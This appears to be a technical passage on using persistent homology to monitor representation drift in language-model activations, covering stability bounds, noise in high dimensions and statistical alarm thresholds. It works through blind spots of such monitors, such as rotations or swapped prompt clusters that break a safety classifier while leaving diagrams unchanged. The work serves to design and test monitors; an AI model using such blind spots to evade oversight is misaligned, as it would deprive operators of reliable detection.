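Four points can gain a loop through an arbitrarily small move. Suppose they are the corners of a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles with side length 1. The four sides and the short diagonal all appear at threshold 1, so the triangles fill immediately and there is no H1 bar. If the short diagonal grows to 1.000001 while the sides stay the same, a loop exists from threshold 1 to 1.000001, and the number of H1 bars goes from zero to one.

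Betti numbers at a fixed threshold can jump much further. A straight row of 250 points spaced 0.999999 apart has one component at threshold 1. If the spacing increases to 1.000001, the row has 250 components, the maximum, even though the bottleneck distance between the two H0 diagrams is only 0.000002.

The area under the whole curve of Betti numbers equals the total persistence, because each bar adds 1 to the count for as long as it lasts. Total persistence is also the $W_1$ distance to an empty diagram. *Detecting bifurcations in dynamical systems with CROCKER plots* (2022) proves a relationship of this kind. A monitor that adds up the counts over all thresholds can therefore have a stability guarantee that the count at any one threshold lacks.

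### Counts over scale and time

A Crocker diagram is a table of Betti numbers with one row for each threshold and one column for each moment, such as a checkpoint. *Move Schedules* (2021) notes that Crocker diagrams are easier to compute than persistence diagrams, because they need only the Betti numbers, but that they are not stable. In practice they may be no easier to compute, since *Detecting bifurcations in dynamical systems with CROCKER plots* reports that all the software its authors knew of computed the full persistence diagram first.

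Topaz (2026), in *Reliable Topology for Dynamic Data*, shows when such a table is reliable. The clearance $\Gamma$ is the smallest gap between any threshold in the table and any pairwise distance at any of the times. If every point moves by less than $\Gamma/2$, no entry changes, because each distance changes by less than $\Gamma$ and so cannot cross a threshold. Every complex therefore keeps the same edges, and the edges determine the rest of a Rips complex.

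Topaz also treats random noise. Suppose independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ disturbs every coordinate of $m$ points in $d$ dimensions at $T$ separate times. The probability that any entry changes is at most

$$\binom{m}{2}\, T\, e^{-\tau^2/2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\Gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} - \sqrt{d}$$

provided that $\tau$ is positive. Topaz applies this to a regular pentagon that grows and shrinks over 51 time steps, with a clearance of 0.032. For $\sigma = 0.002$, the bound is about $10^{-19}$. For $\sigma = 0.008$, it is 186, which says nothing about a probability.

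Both results are hard to apply to activation clouds. With 250 points, 20 checkpoints and 4,096 coordinates, $\Gamma$ would have to be about 99 times $\sigma$ to bring the bound below 1%. But 250 points have 31,125 pairwise distances. If these are spread evenly over a range of 20, neighbouring values are about 0.0006 apart, so the clearance is at most 0.0003 for any threshold within that range. Topaz likewise concludes that certifying that nothing changes is rarely feasible for images of about 500 cells.

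H0 is again easier because its counts change only when the length of an edge in the minimum spanning tree crosses a threshold, and the tree for a 250-point cloud has only 249 edges. If the length of every tree edge differs from a threshold by more than $\delta$, and no pairwise distance changes by more than $\delta$, the number of components at that threshold stays the same.

When the clearance is too small, Topaz limits the size of the change instead. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest number of points near any one point, counting the point itself. "Near" means within the threshold plus twice the largest move. If $q$ points move, the Betti number $\beta_k$ at that threshold changes by at most

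$$q \binom{\Lambda}{k+1}$$

Adding the bound over all thresholds and times limits the total change in the table. This limit depends on local density rather than the size of the whole cloud, as Topaz emphasises, only if few points move, and fine-tuning usually moves all of them. In Topaz's example, where all 500 cells move, the bound allows an average change of 1.2 million loops per entry. It therefore rules out no possible change, because 500 points have only 124,750 edges and can never form that many loops.

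The same formula applies when $q$ points join or leave the cloud, with $\Lambda$ counted within the threshold itself. This case is more useful for input shift, because a few unusual queries may be the only difference between two samples. When Topaz adds one point to the pentagon, the formula allows a change of up to 6 components and 15 loops, but the actual change is at most one of each.

Smoothing can also make counts reliable. *Capturing Dynamics of Time-Varying Data via Topology* (2020) introduces Crocker stacks, which add a smoothing level $\alpha$ to the table. At threshold $t$, they count only the features that exist throughout the range from $t - \alpha$ to $t + \alpha$, which excludes short-lived ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and no pairwise distance has changed by more than 0.02, the bottleneck theorem guarantees that the new count lies between the old counts for smoothing levels of 0.12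 and 0.08. If those two old counts are equal, the new count is the same.

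## Which changes to a representation leave its persistence diagrams the same?

Persistence diagrams stay the same when an activation cloud rotates, when its points swap places, and sometimes even when the distances between points change. The stability theorem has no converse, so a representation can change a lot while its diagrams stay the same.

### Rotated activations

Suppose a safety classifier flags a prompt when the first coordinate of its activation vector is above 0. Harmful prompts lie near (2, 0) and harmless ones near (−2, 0). If further training rotates the activations by 180 degrees about the origin, the classifier gets every prompt wrong. If it rotates them by 90 degrees, every first coordinate is near 0 and the classifier's accuracy is close to chance. In both cases, the bottleneck distance and every Wasserstein distance between the persistence diagrams before and after the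 rotation are 0.

Steering vectors fail in a similar way. If a rotation turns the direction for a concept by 60 degrees, the old steering vector moves activations only half as far along the new direction, and also moves them in unintended directions. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost every direction nearly perpendicular to its original one, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. A feature dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder, relies on thousands of fixed directions, so one rotation can disable most of its features.

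When the clouds are matched, an operator can easily repair a pure rotation by finding the rotation that best fits the old cloud to the new one and applying it to the classifier's direction. But rotation leaves the diagrams unchanged, so they can't be used to detect that a repair is needed. Running the old classifier on probe prompts with known labels would reveal the problem directly.

### Clusters that exchange places

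Whole groups of prompts can trade positions without changing the persistence diagrams, just as two single prompts can. Suppose a probe set has 50 prompts each about cooking, chemistry homework and weapons, and their vectors form three tight clusters centred at 0, 10 and 30 along a line. Fine-tuning then swaps the positions of the chemistry and weapons prompts. The weapons prompts are now 10 from the cooking prompts instead of 30, and a classifier trained on the old positions will label them as chemistry homework.

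If the vectors exchange positions exactly, the diagrams are identical in every degree. In practice the two clusters would differ slightly in internal spacing, and the diagrams would change by about that much. The cloud's centre, total variance and mean pairwise distance don't detect an exact exchange either, because they ignore the labels too. Detecting it requires a method that matches each point before the exchange with the same point after it.

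### Different distances, identical diagrams

Rotations preserve every distance, and an exchange preserves the set of distances. The next two examples change the distances themselves.

Place four points on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 6, then move the second point from 1 to 2. The gaps between neighbours are the same as before but in a different order:

| | Points at 0, 1, 3, 6 | Points at 0, 2, 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|
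| Gaps, from left to right | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| All pairwise distances | 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 |
| Finite H0 deaths | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Bars in H1 and above | none | none |

For points on a line, the minimum spanning tree connects each point to the next, so the H0 deaths are the gaps between adjacent points. The higher diagrams are empty. At threshold $t$, every point joined to the leftmost point lies within $t$ to its right, so those points are also within $t$ of one another. The leftmost point and the points joined to it therefore form a single simplex, and removing the leftmost point cannot create or destroy a hole. The same argument applies as the points are removed one by one from the left, so the complex has no holes at any threshold.

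If 250 points on a line have 249 different gaps, the gaps can be rearranged in any order without changing the diagrams. A monitor might still catch such a change in progress. For example, if four points are at 0, 1, 3 and 6, moving the second point to 2 swaps the first two gaps. When that point is halfway, at 1.5, the deaths are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the bottleneck distance from the original diagram is 0.5. An operator who checks only before and after the move gets a distance of 0 both times.

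The second example never triggers an alarm. Three points in a row, each 1 from the next, have two H0 deaths, both at 1. If the row is bent at the middle point into a right angle, the distance between the end points falls from 2 to 1.414. The two short edges still connect all three points at threshold 1, and the length of the longest side never appears in a diagram, as with the 3-4-5 triangle earlier. The diagrams therefore stay the same during the bend, and would do so until the angle reached 60 degrees, where the end points are 1 apart.

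Likewise, no birth or death in any degree depends on the longest distance in a cloud of three or more points, so long as it remains the longest. Call its end points $p$ and $q$. Just before their edge appears, every other edge is present, so the complex consists of two solid simplices, one containing every point except $p$ and the other every point except $q$, glued along the face they share. This complex has no holes, and adding the last edge turns it into a single solid simplex, which has no holes either.

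### Whole families with the same diagrams

Smith and Kurlin (2024) show in *Generic families of finite metric spaces with identical or trivial 1-dimensional persistence* that examples like these are common. They describe families of point clouds with the same H1 diagram, in which a cloud stays in its family when its points move slightly. They begin with several ten-point sets in the plane that have different shapes. Each set has eight H0 bars ending at 1, one ending at 2 (as edge lengths), and no H1 bars.

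Their main theorem shows that adding a "tail" to any point cloud leaves its H1 diagram the same, however many points the tail has. A row of points is a tail if the line through any two of them is within 45 degrees of one fixed direction. The tail starts at a point $v$ on the outside of the cloud and leads away from it, so that the angle at $v$ between any tail point and any other cloud point is more than 90 degrees. An edge from the tail to the cloud is then the longest side of a triangle with its third corner at $v$. That triangle fills as soon as the edge appears, so the edge cannot start a new loop.

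The tail can also bend within these limits without changing H1. If the distances between neighbouring points in the tail stay the same, H0 doesn't change either. Smith and Kurlin prove the result for H1 and leave higher degrees as an open problem.

Spaces with infinitely many points can differ even more. *Vietoris-Rips Persistent Homology, Injective Metric Spaces, and The Filling Radius* compares a circle to the same circle with branching trees attached, measuring distances along the curves. The two spaces have identical Rips diagrams in every degree, but longer trees make the Gromov-Hausdorff distance between them as large as we like. A finite sample from the second space would have extra H0 bars for the points on the trees, but with dense sampling all those bars would be short.

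### How many distances do the diagrams fix?

A fibre of the persistence map is the set of all clouds that share the same diagrams. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* studies fibres by identifying the pairwise distances that the diagrams record. An edge is critical if its length gives the birth or death of some bar. For a generic cloud (one without special coincidences, such as two equal distances), a small movement of the points leaves all the diagrams unchanged exactly when it preserves the lengths of the critical edges.

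The problem is then one of rigidity, with each critical edge treated as a steel rod and each point as a flexible joint. If this structure can flex, the cloud can change shape without changing its diagrams, but if it is rigid, every sufficiently small change of shape alters a diagram. Three points always give a flexible structure because only the two shorter sides are critical. A slightly uneven square in the plane is rigid because its four sides and its shorter diagonal are all critical.

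The paper also has a global result for generic point clouds in two or more dimensions, with at least two more points than dimensions. If the critical edge lengths of such a cloud determine all its other distances, then its diagrams determine the cloud up to isometry.

Activation clouds are far from meeting these conditions. If a 250-point cloud has 100 loops, its H0 and H1 diagrams record at most 249 deaths of components, 100 births of loops and 100 deaths of loops, which together account for 449 of its 31,125 pairwise distances, or 1.4%. In a space with 249 or more dimensions, the remaining distances of a generic cloud can all change slightly and independently without changing these diagrams, because moving the points can produce any combination of small distance changes. The theorem covers only changes too small to alter the order of the distances, but the bent row shows that much larger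 changes can also leave the diagrams the same.

Computing higher degrees doesn't solve this. Suppose a rigid rod joins each pair of points whose distance is critical, meaning that it appears as a birth or death in one of the diagrams. When there are at most one more points than dimensions, the structure is rigid only if a rod joins every pair. The longest distance is never critical, so at least one rod is always missing. Every generic cloud of 250 activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates can therefore change shape while its diagrams stay the same in all degrees.

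Adding prompts helps little. In 4,096 dimensions, the global theorem requires at least 4,098 prompts, and a cloud of that size can be rigid only if at least 8,394,752 of its 8,394,753 distances are critical. In the plane, 250 points need only 497 well-placed critical edges, and H0 already supplies 249 of them.

In a July 2026 talk also called *Fibers of point cloud persistence*, Theran, a co-author of the paper, reviewed what remains unknown. Nobody has found general conditions that guarantee a cloud has the kind of critical graph the global theorem requires, although some infinite families based on grids do. It is also unknown whether any other clouds are determined by their diagrams.

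### Persistence records more than topology

Stretching a loop changes its bar, as happened when the unit square became a rectangle. Persistent homology therefore depends on geometry as well as topology, though people often say it ignores geometry. A monitor based on it can respond to stretching that leaves the same components and loops in place.

Graphs give an exact rule. Adams and Coskunuzer (2021), in *Geometric Approaches on Persistent Homology*, take a connected graph in which every edge has length 1 and measure distances by the shortest path. They show that all the H1 bars are born at 1. A loop of length $\ell$, taken from a shortest possible set of independent loops, dies at

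$$\left\lceil \frac{\ell}{3} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The reason is that three points spread evenly around the loop are about $\ell/3$ apart. Once the threshold reaches that distance, they form a filled triangle, and the three remaining arcs fill in as well. A loop of length 12 dies at 4 and a loop of length 24 dies at 8, even though topology treats them as the same shape. *1-Dimensional Intrinsic Persistence of Geodesic Spaces* (2017) gives a continuous version, in which edges can have any length and the bar runs from 0 to exactly $\ell/3$.

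Short bars can carry geometric information too. In *Persistent Homology Detects Curvature* (2020), Bubenik, Hull and colleagues sampled points from discs of constant curvature. Every disc has the same topology, with one component and no holes, so the discs can't be distinguished by their long bars. The researchers averaged the persistence landscapes of many samples and used standard statistical and machine-learning methods to recover the curvature from these averages.

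Curvature affects the bars because it affects distances. Two points at distance 1 from the centre of a disc, in perpendicular directions, are 1.41 apart if the disc is flat, 1.27 apart if it lies on a sphere of radius 1, and 1.51 apart if it has a constant curvature of −1, like a saddle. Such small differences throughout a sample change its many short bars.

In *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology*, Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022) tested persistent homology on three tasks using points sampled from two- and three-dimensional shapes: counting a shape's holes, estimating its curvature and deciding whether it is convex. Persistent homology did better than several alternatives, including PointNet, a neural network designed for point clouds. It also performed well with little training data and on noisy or transformed test shapes. The convexity test grew each shape outwards from a line,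 rather than using a Rips filtration, and checked whether the growing region ever had more than one piece, which a convex shape never does.

In both studies, researchers knew the curvature of their training shapes and could learn which pattern of bars went with it. An operator watching a language model has no curvature labels. Short bars also depend on the number and density of points, so a change in them could have several explanations. Still, deleting short bars as noise before comparing two diagrams would discard information about the cloud's shape.

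### Keeping the zero-length bars

The program doesn't detect the bend in the row because it discards the triangle's bar, which is born and dies at the same threshold. Mémoli and Zhou keep such bars. They call the full list a verbose barcode and the usual list a concise one. The verbose barcode changes in both examples. In degree 1, the straight row has a zero-length bar at 2 and the bent row has one at 1.414. For the four points on a line, the bars are at 3, 5 and 6 before the move and at 3, 4 and 6 after it.

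They are also stable. Mémoli and Zhou compare two clouds of the same size by matching the bars in their lists one to one, leaving none unmatched. The resulting distance between the lists is at most the largest change in any pairwise distance between points. For the bent row, this distance is 0.586, equal to the largest change, while the ordinary bottleneck distance is 0.

For clouds of different sizes, the distance is the smallest one obtainable by repeating points until the sizes agree. It lies between the ordinary bottleneck distance and twice the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, so an alarm based on it still proves a real difference between the clouds. The earlier argument about slow drift relied on the triangle inequality, but nobody knows whether this distance satisfies it in degree 1 and above.

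The price is a much longer list. A cloud of $n$ points has

$$\binom{n-1}{k+1}$$

verbose bars in each degree $k$ from 1 to $n-2$. For 250 points, that is 30,876 bars in degree 1. Many algorithms already find these pairs and simply don't report them, and Mémoli and Zhou needed only a small modification of Ripser to extract them. Comparing the lists is more work than computing them.

Much of the information the extra bars add is available without computing homology. Each edge either merges two components or creates a cycle, possibly one that is filled immediately. The finite H0 deaths and the verbose H1 births therefore list every pairwise distance exactly once. Sorting the pairwise distances directly gives the same list, which is enough to detect the change in both examples.

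Verbose barcodes have blind spots as well. Mémoli and Zhou give two five-point clouds that share all their verbose barcodes:

| | First cloud | Second cloud |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | Two points, 0.5 apart | Two points, 0.5 apart, and a third at distance 1 from both |
| Other cluster | Three points, each 1 from the others | Two points, 1 apart |
| Distance between clusters | 2 | 2 |

If these were five prompts, one would have moved from one cluster to the other, and an operator might want to know about that change.

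### Diagrams from every direction

The persistent homology transform replaces a single diagram with one for every direction in space. For each direction, a flat surface sweeps through the shape, and the diagram records the components and holes of the part the surface has passed. *Persistent Homology Transform for Modeling Shapes and Surfaces* (Turner, Mukherjee and Boyer, 2014) proved that the full collection of diagrams determines the shape in two and three dimensions. Skraba and Turner proved stability results for the transform.

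The simplest way to apply this to an activation cloud is to sweep through the points without joining them. Each point starts a component when the surface reaches it and no component ever dies, so the diagram for one direction lists the points' positions along that direction. For the four points on a line, sweeping along the line gives 0, 1, 3 and 6 before the move and 0, 2, 3 and 6 after it. If the row of three points starts at 0, 1 and 2 along an axis, the positions along that axis become 0, 1 and 1 after one arm bends to a right angle.

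Unlike the other methods, this one detects rotations, because the directions stay fixed while the cloud turns. That suits an operator who depends on a linear classifier, but someone who regards rotations as harmless would get unwanted alarms. Shifting the whole cloud would also trigger alarms.

Choosing the directions is the main difficulty. In the plane, 36 directions provide coverage at 10-degree intervals, but the number needed for similar coverage grows exponentially with dimension. Using only the 4,096 coordinate axes would compare each neuron's activation distribution separately, which can miss a change in how neurons vary together. For example, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same coordinates on each axis as the points (0, 1) and (1, 0). A sweep along the diagonal would distinguish the two pairs, giving 0 and 1.414 for the first and 0.707 twice for the second.

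### Diagrams of many small subsets

Another approach computes diagrams for many small subsets of each of two point clouds and compares the two collections. Solomon, Wagner and Bendich (2021) call this distributed persistence in *From Geometry to Topology*. They prove that if the collections are similar, the clouds must be similar too, within bounds that depend on the subset size. Ordinary stability guarantees only the converse, that similar clouds have similar diagrams. Small subsets mainly capture geometry and large ones capture topology. Computing diagrams for a suitable random sample of subsets is enough.

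The size of the subsets matters even in our small examples. A pair of points has one finite H0 bar, whose length is the distance between them, so the diagrams of all the pairs together give the list of pairwise distances. That list changes when the row is bent. Subsets of three don't detect the bend, because the only one is the whole row, whose diagram stays the same. The two five-point clouds have the same list of distances, so pairs can't distinguish them, but subsets of three can, because only the first cloud contains three points whose finite H0 bars both end at 1.

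Pairwise distances are also less informative in high dimensions. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* restates an older theorem of Boutin and Kemper that the list of pairwise distances determines a generic cloud up to isometry if there are at least two more points than dimensions. With fewer points, the list may not determine the cloud. For example, if four points in three-dimensional space have six slightly different pairwise distances, assigning those distances to the edges in different ways gives 30 tetrahedra, none of which is a rotation or reflection of another.

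Using subsets reduces the effect of outliers, but without sampling, the computation required rises quickly with subset size. One outlier can determine the bottleneck distance for a whole 250-point cloud, but it belongs to only 0.8% of the pairs and 1.2% of the subsets of three.

*Curvature Sets Over Persistence Diagrams* (2021) collects the H1 diagrams of all four-point subsets of a space and shows that, for some metric graphs, they determine the number and lengths of the loops. It leaves open which broader classes of spaces such collections can distinguish. In *Barcode Embeddings for Metric Graphs*, Oudot and Solomon (2017) instead collect one barcode for each point of a graph. They prove that this collection distinguishes any graph from those sufficiently similar to it, and that no two graphs within a generic set have the same collection.

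Smith and Kurlin point to the pointwise distance distribution as an alternative that needs no homology. For every point, it lists the distances to the other points in increasing order, without recording which point is which. It detects the differences in the bent row, the reordered gaps and the five-point example. Its developers used it to make more than 200 billion comparisons among over 660,000 crystals in two days on an ordinary desktop computer. It cannot distinguish some different clouds in three dimensions, but it is a strong baseline for the topological remedies.

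The methods compare as follows on the first four examples:

| Method | Rotation | Clusters exchange places | Gaps reordered | Row bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diagrams, all degrees | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Verbose barcodes | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Diagrams of all pairs | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Pointwise distance distribution | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
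| Persistent homology transform | Catches | Misses | Catches | Catches |

The transform fails to detect a rotation only if the rotation maps the cloud exactly onto itself. None of the five methods can detect an exact exchange of clusters, because the set of points is the same before and after it.

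## Can drift be told from noise in thousands of dimensions?

Noise can hide changes that would otherwise show up in a persistence diagram, and the problem grows with the number of coordinates. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each of a vector's 4,096 coordinates, the squared changes add up to about 4,096. The vector therefore moves by about 64, the square root of that sum, even though no single coordinate changes much.

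The stability theorem still holds, but when every vector moves by 64, it only limits the bottleneck distance to 128. Noise also makes the pairwise distances more alike. If two vectors are a true distance $D$ apart, and independent noise with variance $\nu$ disturbs each of their $d$ coordinates, the noisy distance is about

$$\sqrt{D^2 + 2\nu d}$$

For $\nu = 1$ and $d = 4{,}096$ this gives:

| True distance | Noisy distance |
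|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5 |
| 10 | 91.1 |
| 20 | 92.7 |
| 100 | 134.9 |

Each noisy distance also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 1. From a single distance, an operator could hardly tell two prompts whose true vectors are 10 apart from two prompts with the same true vector. Every birth and death in a diagram is a single distance, so the diagrams have the same problem. Noise affects averages much less. If two groups of 125 prompts have true centres 10 apart, their noisy averages are about 12.9 apart, compared with 8.1 if the centres coincide, and these distances vary by only about 0.1.

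### How noise changes the diagrams

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) worked out how the diagrams change as the number of coordinates $d$ grows. They take a fixed number of points whose true positions differ in only a few coordinates, and add independent noise with mean 0 and variance $\nu$ to every coordinate. As $d$ increases, the ratio of every noisy distance to $\sqrt{2\nu d}$ approaches 1. The cloud therefore comes to resemble a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, whose vertices are all equally far apart.

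In H0, the bottleneck distance between the clean and noisy diagrams is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\nu d}}{4}$$

plus a term that stays bounded. Hiraoka and colleagues measure thresholds as radii, so for $\nu = 1$ and $d = 4{,}096$ the distance is about 22.6, or 45.3 as an edge length. The second figure is half of 90.5, because every finite H0 bar in the noisy diagram ends near 90.5. If the clean cloud has only short bars, the cheapest matching leaves the long ones unmatched, at a cost of half their length.

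In H1 and above, the bottleneck distance stays bounded as $d$ grows, but this does not mean the original loops survive. A regular simplex has no loops in the Rips filtration, because all its edges and triangles appear at the same threshold. The noisy cloud can have a few loops, but they are born near 90.5 and soon fill in, far from the original loops in the diagram. With probability approaching 1, the closest match for an original loop is the diagonal, as if the noise had deleted the loop. The bottleneck distance is then at least half the persistence of the longest-lived original loop.

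Čech diagrams do worse, with an error that grows like $\sqrt{d}$ in every degree. Points 90.5 apart produce Čech loops, as the corners of the equilateral triangle did in an earlier section. Here the loops last from radius 45.3 to 52.3, whatever the shape of the original cloud.

In thousands of dimensions, even a little noise in each coordinate can exceed the distances between neighbouring points. In one simulation, Hiraoka and colleagues sampled 500 points from a square of side length 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. In 10,000 dimensions, this noise alone puts two points about 0.45 apart, roughly ten times the typical distance between nearest neighbours in the original sample.

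A monitor would usually compare two noisy clouds. If the noise level stays the same, both diagrams are close to that of the same regular simplex, so they are close to each other even if the underlying shapes differ. The monitor would raise few false alarms but miss real drift. If the noise level rises by 10%, the typical distance between points rises from 90.5 to 99.6. The H0 bars then grow by about 9, and the monitor may raise an alarm even though the underlying shape is the same.

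Hiraoka and colleagues propose normalised principal component analysis as a partial repair. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which a cloud varies most and keeps only the points' positions along the first few. The normalised version also rescales these directions so that the cloud varies equally along each. If the noise is Gaussian and the procedure keeps as many directions as the original cloud had, the features of the Rips diagram no longer move away as $d$ grows. But in the same limit, the diagram converges to the one the procedure would give for the noise alone, so it would be useless for detecting drift.

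This result assumes that the number of points stays fixed while the number of coordinates grows without limit. With many points and fewer coordinates, principal component analysis can work. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) tried both versions on noisy loops with 1,000 points in up to 50 dimensions. Normalisation gave no consistent benefit. Both versions needed the right number of directions, because too many let noise back in and too few lost the shape. The right number is usually unknown in real data.

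### Finding a circle in 50 dimensions

Damrich and colleagues also measured how much noise it takes to hide a loop. They placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. Their score was the gap between the two longest H1 bars, divided by the length of the longest. The score runs from 0 to 1, and they set it to 0 if every loop died before the threshold reached 1.25 times its birth value.

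With Euclidean distance in 50 dimensions, the score fell to zero at a $\sigma$ of about 0.2. With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.25, the method found no persistent loop once there were about 30 or more dimensions. In 50 dimensions, noise of that size puts two points 2.5 apart even if their true positions coincide, more than the diameter of the circle. Points on opposite sides of the circle are only about 3.2 apart.

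In two dimensions, noise puts a few points in the middle of the circle, and they fill the loop early. In 50 dimensions, the middle stays empty, but the loop still disappears because all the distances between points have become similar.

The most successful remedy replaced Euclidean distance with spectral distances. These are computed from a graph that joins each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, since neighbours remain informative even when distances have become similar. Shortest-path distances along the same kind of graph are vulnerable to a single stray edge across the circle, which creates a shortcut, and they did only slightly better than Euclidean distance.

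Spectral distances use random walks, which depend on all the routes between two points. The first, effective resistance, starts from

$$\tilde d_{ij} = \frac{H_{ij} + H_{ji}}{\operatorname{vol}(G)}$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from point $i$ to point $j$, and $\operatorname{vol}(G)$ is the total number of edge ends in the graph. In large graphs this value depends almost entirely on how many neighbours $i$ and $j$ have, so Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version that subtracts those local terms. The second, diffusion distance, compares where two walks are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. The corrected effective resistance combines the squares of all the diffusion distances except those for the shortest times.

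Both distances found the circle reliably at noise levels where Euclidean distance failed, and they kept working in more than ten times as many dimensions before failing. They also scored highest on six sets of gene-activity measurements from single cells, where biologists expect loops such as the cell-division cycle. On a torus, though, effective resistance was no better than Euclidean distance, and diffusion distance did poorly. Damrich and colleagues report each method's results at its best settings for each dataset, and they have no proof that spectral distances overcome high-dimensional noise. They suggest neural-network activations as an application but did not test any.

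A drift monitor that used these distances would miss uniform growth of the cloud, because every point would keep the same neighbours. An arbitrarily small movement can also change which point is another's $k$-th nearest neighbour, adding or removing an edge and making the spectral distances jump. The bottleneck distance is still at most the largest change in any spectral distance, but an alarm no longer proves that some vector moved by a known amount.

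### Are activations noisy in this way?

Both studies add independent noise of equal size to every coordinate. This is a reasonable model for gene activity, because many genes have a constant true level but noisy measurements. Activations have no such measurement noise if inference involves no randomness.

Training can introduce randomness, for instance through the order of the training data. But each weight affects the activations for many prompts in many coordinates, so the resulting movements are far from independent. A movement that all prompts share is a translation, which leaves the distance matrix unchanged.

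Correlated coordinates also weaken the effect of high dimension. Suppose the noise still moves each vector by about 64, but only along 10 directions. The distances between pure-noise points then vary by about 22% instead of 1%, so the cloud doesn't approach a regular simplex. The number of independent directions in the noise therefore matters more than the number of coordinates. Operators could check how training noise behaves in their own model by fine-tuning several copies with different random seeds and comparing the distance matrices.

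The calculation for independent noise shows that a diagram can be unreliable even when a stability theorem applies and the noise in each coordinate is small. It doesn't predict how far a particular model's diagram will move.

### Sampling error with fresh inputs

Under input shift, the randomness comes from the inputs. Each window is a new sample of inputs from one period, such as 500 queries from one week, so its diagram differs from the diagram of the whole distribution.

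Chazal, Glisse and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis*, give the size of this error for $n$ independent points. Their target is the diagram of the support, which is roughly the set of all places where a point can fall. They assume that a ball of radius $r$ around any point of the support has a probability of at least $a r^b$, up to a maximum of 1. The exponent $b$ acts as the intrinsic dimension of the data, so it is 1 for points spread evenly along a curve and 2 for a surface. The expected error is then

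$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_B\big] \ \le\ C \left( \frac{\ln n}{n} \right)^{1/b}$$

where $C$ depends only on $a$ and $b$. They also prove that, apart from the logarithm, no other way of estimating the diagram can have a better worst-case rate.

If we ignore the logarithm, halving the error takes $2^b$ times as much data, which is 4 times for $b = 2$, 32 times for $b = 5$ and 1,024 times for $b = 10$. The logarithm increases these factors, so for $b = 10$, halving the bound for a window of 250 inputs would take about 620,000 inputs.

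The rate is too pessimistic for comparing two windows of equal size. Gaps between sampled points lengthen the H0 bars in both windows by similar amounts, so the two diagrams can be much closer to each other than either is to the diagram of the support. The rate matters more when the claim is that a loop in one window exists in the whole distribution.

The limit depends only on the support, so it is also unaffected by how often each kind of input occurs. If a type of harmful query rises from 1% to 30% of the traffic, the support stays the same, and with enough data the old and new diagrams converge to the same limit. In windows of realistic size, the bars would still change somewhat, because the points from a more common type of query lie closer together.

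Comparing two checkpoints on a fixed probe set avoids this sampling error, since both point clouds come from the same prompts. The diagrams can prove that the model's activations changed on these 250 prompts, but any estimate of how much they changed on other prompts, such as typical traffic, is still subject to that error.

### Setting a threshold

The bounds above contain constants that an operator doesn't know, so a practical threshold has to come from data. One way is to take reference windows from a period without drift, compute the distance from each one to the reference diagram, and set the threshold at the largest distance. If the windows are independent and nothing has changed, a new window's distance exceeds the largest of 19 earlier ones with probability 1 in 20. Reducing this false alarm rate to 1 in 100 takes 99 reference windows, or nearly two years of weekly data.

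The same idea works for checkpoints if the operator has a set of updates known to be harmless. Those updates should resemble the ones the monitor will later be used on, because a threshold based on short training runs would cause false alarms during long ones.

A permutation test needs only two windows. The program pools their inputs, shuffles them, divides them into two groups of the original sizes and computes the distance between the groups' diagrams. After $N$ shuffles, the p-value is

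$$p = \frac{1 + K}{N + 1}$$

where $K$ is the number of shuffles whose distance was at least as large as the real one. Nakayama (2025), in *Persistence-Based Statistics for Detecting Structural Changes in High-Dimensional Point Clouds*, used 200 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005.

The permutation test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if nothing has changed. Queries from one conversation resemble each other, so the test should shuffle whole conversations rather than single queries. The test is unnecessary when comparing two checkpoints on a fixed probe set, because any difference beyond rounding error is real.

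Confidence sets instead estimate the uncertainty of each diagram separately. *On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* (2013) describes the aim as finding a radius $c$ such that the true diagram is within bottleneck distance $c$ of the estimated one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Any bar longer than $2c$ is significant by the survival rule from the section on alarms. For two windows with radii $c_1$ and $c_2$, the triangle inequality gives an alarm threshold of $c_1 + c_2$. If each radius holds with 97.5% probability, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

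Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, use the stability theorem to find the radius of the confidence set. They estimate an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance between the sample and the underlying shape, which also bounds the bottleneck distance between their Čech diagrams. The method assumes independent points on a smooth, closed shape, with no region where points are extremely rare. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) notes that confidence sets based on stability are often wider than necessary. A monitor that used them would therefore miss some changes.

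The bootstrap can avoid this by estimating the variation in the diagrams directly. It resamples the observed data with replacement and measures how much the result varies. However, resampling duplicates points, which distorts a Rips diagram. Drawing 250 times from 250 points gives only about 158 distinct points, and each of the roughly 92 duplicates adds an H0 bar of length zero. If the original bars were all about 5 long, at least 92 of them would be unmatched, and the bottleneck distance would be at least 2.5 without any real change.

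*An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* reports that directly bootstrapping the bottleneck distance is valid for diagrams of a density estimate, a smooth function that shows how concentrated the points are in each place. *TopP&R* (2023) also uses the density but finds the radius from the largest difference between the original estimate and resampled ones. The stability theorem for functions guarantees that the bottleneck distance is no larger than this difference. Births and deaths in these diagrams are density levels, not distances. Estimating a density in thousands of dimensions is very hard, and Damrich and colleagues note this difficulty for an existing method that uses robust density estimates.

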